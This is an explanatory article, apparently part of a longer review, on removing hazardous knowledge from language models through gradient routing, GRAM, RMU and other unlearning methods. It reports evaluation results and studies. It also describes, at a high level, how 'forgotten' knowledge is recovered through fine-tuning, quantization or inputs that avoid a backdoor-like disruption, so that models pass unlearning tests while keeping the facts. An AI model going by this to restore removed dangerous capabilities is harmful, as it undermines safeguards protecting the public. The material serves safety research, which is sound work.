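Shilov and colleagues tested how well removal works when some labels are missing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Filtering out the labelled Spanish before training would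 have left the model with the full effect of all 144 million. The leakage, measured as this percentage, stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest was still tiny by current standards.

Absorption seems to partly explain why so little Spanish leaked into the other weights. Even without masks, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did. But its updates to the other weights were about as large as those from English text, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage.

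A second experiment used real classification errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The table shows what share of the ordinary training compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to match each result. A good method has a low figure for biology and high figures elsewhere.

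| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on other subjects because the compute saved by filtering was used to train on those subjects. For masking, the loss on these subjects is equivalent to about 5% of the compute. Masking clearly beats the stricter filter, since it removed more biology and kept nearly twice as much of the related sciences. Its advantage over the narrower filter is less obvious, because lowering biology from 5% to 1% would mean losing a third of the related knowledge. Shilov and colleagues favour masking because it removed more biology at any given level of other knowledge, but that comparison uses filtered models that had not finished training.

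The deletion also accounts for less of the result than it appears to from the table, because the masked model had learned biology poorly and reached only 15% on the same measure before the deletion. Such poor learning is a drawback for a developer who wants to keep the full version for trusted biologists. A model with a looser form of masking reached 70% before the deletion and 12% after it.

Shilov and colleagues then measured how much retraining it took to bring biology back to the level of an unfiltered model. RMU took 13 million tokens of biology, the narrower filter took 85 million, and the stricter filter and masking each took 92 million. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so masking took about two-thirds of the original amount to undo, compared with a tenth for RMU. This is good evidence that masking keeps most of the knowledge out of the remaining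 weights, but it doesn't show that masking is harder to undo than filtering.

All of these figures come from the loss on biology articles, because the models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. Removal also can't stop a capable model from using information in the prompt.

### Larger models and other kinds of removal

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a version of gradient routing that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM gives every layer a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. While the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology group can change. The main experiment used four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Since a developer can keep or delete each subject's neurons independently, a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of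 the model.

In tests of GRAM, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and it didn't reduce general performance. This held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between keeping a group and deleting it widened as the models grew. Restoring the removed knowledge was about as hard as it was after filtering, while an unlearning method applied after training was easy to undo. The tests measured only how well the models predict text, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

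Even if a removal method works as well as filtering the training data, the removal may not be permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested filtering in open-weight protein models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone with enough data and compute can train a model on a subject that was absent from its original training data, so removal can at best make an ability take as much data and compute to restore as it would to learn from scratch.

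A subject such as virology is also easier to label than a behaviour such as deception. Cloud and colleagues first tried removing a behaviour from a program that learned to reach two kinds of square in a small grid. They routed each behaviour to its own part of the network, so they could switch off the unwanted one. With labels for 5% of the attempts, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to language models, with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. Its method, GRAFT, collects the unwanted behaviour in a detachable adapter during fine-tuning.

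GRAFT doesn't require a new model, but it deals with behaviour learned during fine-tuning. Models usually learn hazardous knowledge much earlier, and it spreads through their weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving such knowledge after training into removable "experts", the sub-networks that divide the work in some large models. If this proves reliable, developers could get some of the benefit of routing without training a new model from scratch.

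### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning usually means further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) distinguishes three main approaches. Some methods use gradients to make the unwanted text less probable, some train the model to disprefer the unwanted answers, and others change the model's hidden states.

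RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model so that hazardous text produces hidden states near a random direction, while the states for other text stay close to what they were. Later layers then receive states that are of little use for answering questions about hazardous topics. The facts may still be in the weights, since the training only had to stop the model from using them.

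The standard test for removal methods is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. A model can score near 25% and still contain the knowledge being tested, as *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows. Redirecting a model's activations at run time lowered its score on the computer security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, with little effect on general knowledge. The method left the weights unchanged, so the model still contained all its original knowledge.

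Fraser and Wielopolski, in their 2025 description of RMU, called the distinction between masking and true removal unclear. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for computer security and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study.

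Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism behind the more general kind of unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input triggers. Text about computer security disrupts the model's processing, which lowers its score without erasing the facts. The model can therefore pass an unlearning test that uses similar text but still reveal the facts when the input doesn't trigger the disruption.

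Other recent studies also found that unlearning can fail. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests could still reveal it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports a recovery rate of up to 84.3%. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods stop working, even without an attack, after the model is compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to save memory.

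Recovery scores may also overstate how much knowledge a model has regained. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a study posted on LessWrong, only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text, so a model may sometimes have chosen the right option without having recovered the knowledge.

Hiding knowledge can still be useful. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut a small Qwen model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, while the model's score on the computer security questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper describes this as steering the model towards refusal rather than erasing facts. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", accepts that non-disclosure is often enough when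 the goal is only to control outputs. This may apply to a company that runs its own model, but not to one that publishes the weights.

Even a method that really erased facts would have to erase the right ones. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on documents that contained both unique facts and facts found elsewhere. The methods either erased shared facts that the model should have kept or failed to remove all of the unique ones. GRAM and filtering face a similar problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

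### How a model can compensate for a missing part

Deleting the right component may not remove an ability, because the rest of the model can compensate. Suppose three paths through the network add 4, 3 and 3 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 5. Deleting the strongest path leaves a score of 6, so the model still answers correctly. It fails only after losing a second path, which lowers the score to 3. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts usually survive until many neurons have changed.

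Rescaling between layers can add to the effect by amplifying whatever remains. A later component may also respond to the deletion, since one that normally suppresses a well-supported answer will suppress it less once some of that support is removed.

Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that, with further training, models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the neurons responsible for it. They suggest that finding every part of a trained model that contributes to a concept may be too hard, which is the completeness problem. Routing addresses this problem during training, by keeping the model from forming other paths for the concept when it learns from labelled text.

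### Turning a concept down instead of deleting it

Deletion also causes collateral damage when concepts share neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared setting shared neurons to zero with turning them down only when they seemed to be representing the target concept. Their method uses the fact that a neuron may respond to several concepts at different strengths. For each activation x, it estimates the probability that the target concept produced it:

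π = f(x | target) / sum of f(x | concept) over all concepts

Here f measures how common that activation is for a given concept. The method then multiplies the activation by 1 − π. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50, a value three times as common in sports news as in all other news combined. Then π is 0.75, and the activation falls to 12.5. At a value typical of business news, π would be near zero and the neuron would keep almost all of its activation.

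Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with five sets of labelled text, covering categories such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech. They edited either the model's own neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target category minus the average drop on the others. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The table gives averages over the five sets, and the autoencoder in these results had about 65,000 features.

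| What they edited | Edit | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | Set to zero | 0.11 | 18.3 |
| The model's own neurons | Partial suppression | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder features | Set to zero | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| Autoencoder features | Partial suppression | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Partial suppression damaged the model's language far less, especially without the autoencoder. It raised perplexity the least in all 25 comparisons on Gemma. Another partial method, AURA, was more selective by this measure in 14 of them but raised perplexity more.

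These edits happen at run time, so the results don't test permanence. The edits can treat a sports activation differently from a business one, but permanent deletion can't, because a deleted weight is gone for every input. Clean deletion therefore requires the concept to be in a part of the model that doesn't also represent other concepts. Gradient routing and the repulsive penalties in SCA both try to create this separation.

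### Routing gradients or shaping activations

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from a labelled example but mostly doesn't constrain the resulting hidden states. SCA lets any weight learn from the example and controls where its hidden states point. With either method, a developer can finish by deleting a known set of weights, but a second copy of the concept could remain in the general weights. In gradient routing, masking stops the general weights from learning the concept from labelled text, and absorption reduces how much they learn of it from unlabelled text. SCA's anchor penalty doesn't stop the general weights from learning the concept, so it gives less protection against the bypasses that Fraser worries about in transformers.

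The drawback of this protection is that deletion can remove more than the concept. If a developer labels whole documents, the reserved weights also learn whatever else is peculiar to those documents, and the model loses it when those weights are deleted. If every novel that contains a lie were routed this way, the model could lose much of what it might have learned from fiction. Under SCA, the general weights would still learn from those novels, and a developer could also suppress the concept to varying degrees at run time. SCA also used fewer labels in its colour experiments, although Cloud and colleagues needed only a single token for California.

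The evidence for permanent removal is much stronger for routing than for SCA. Researchers have deleted routed knowledge from models trained on ordinary text and measured how hard it was to restore, but they have so far used SCA only to delete a colour from small autoencoders. Fraser and Wielopolski suspect that even this deletion may leave traces that make the colour easier to restore.

The same could be true of routing, because the general weights are trained alongside the reserved ones throughout and may adapt to them. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, the masked model relearned biology no faster than models that had never trained on the biology articles, which is some evidence that such traces don't make biology much easier to relearn. A similar test for SCA would compare how quickly two colour networks learn red, one with red deleted and one never trained on it.
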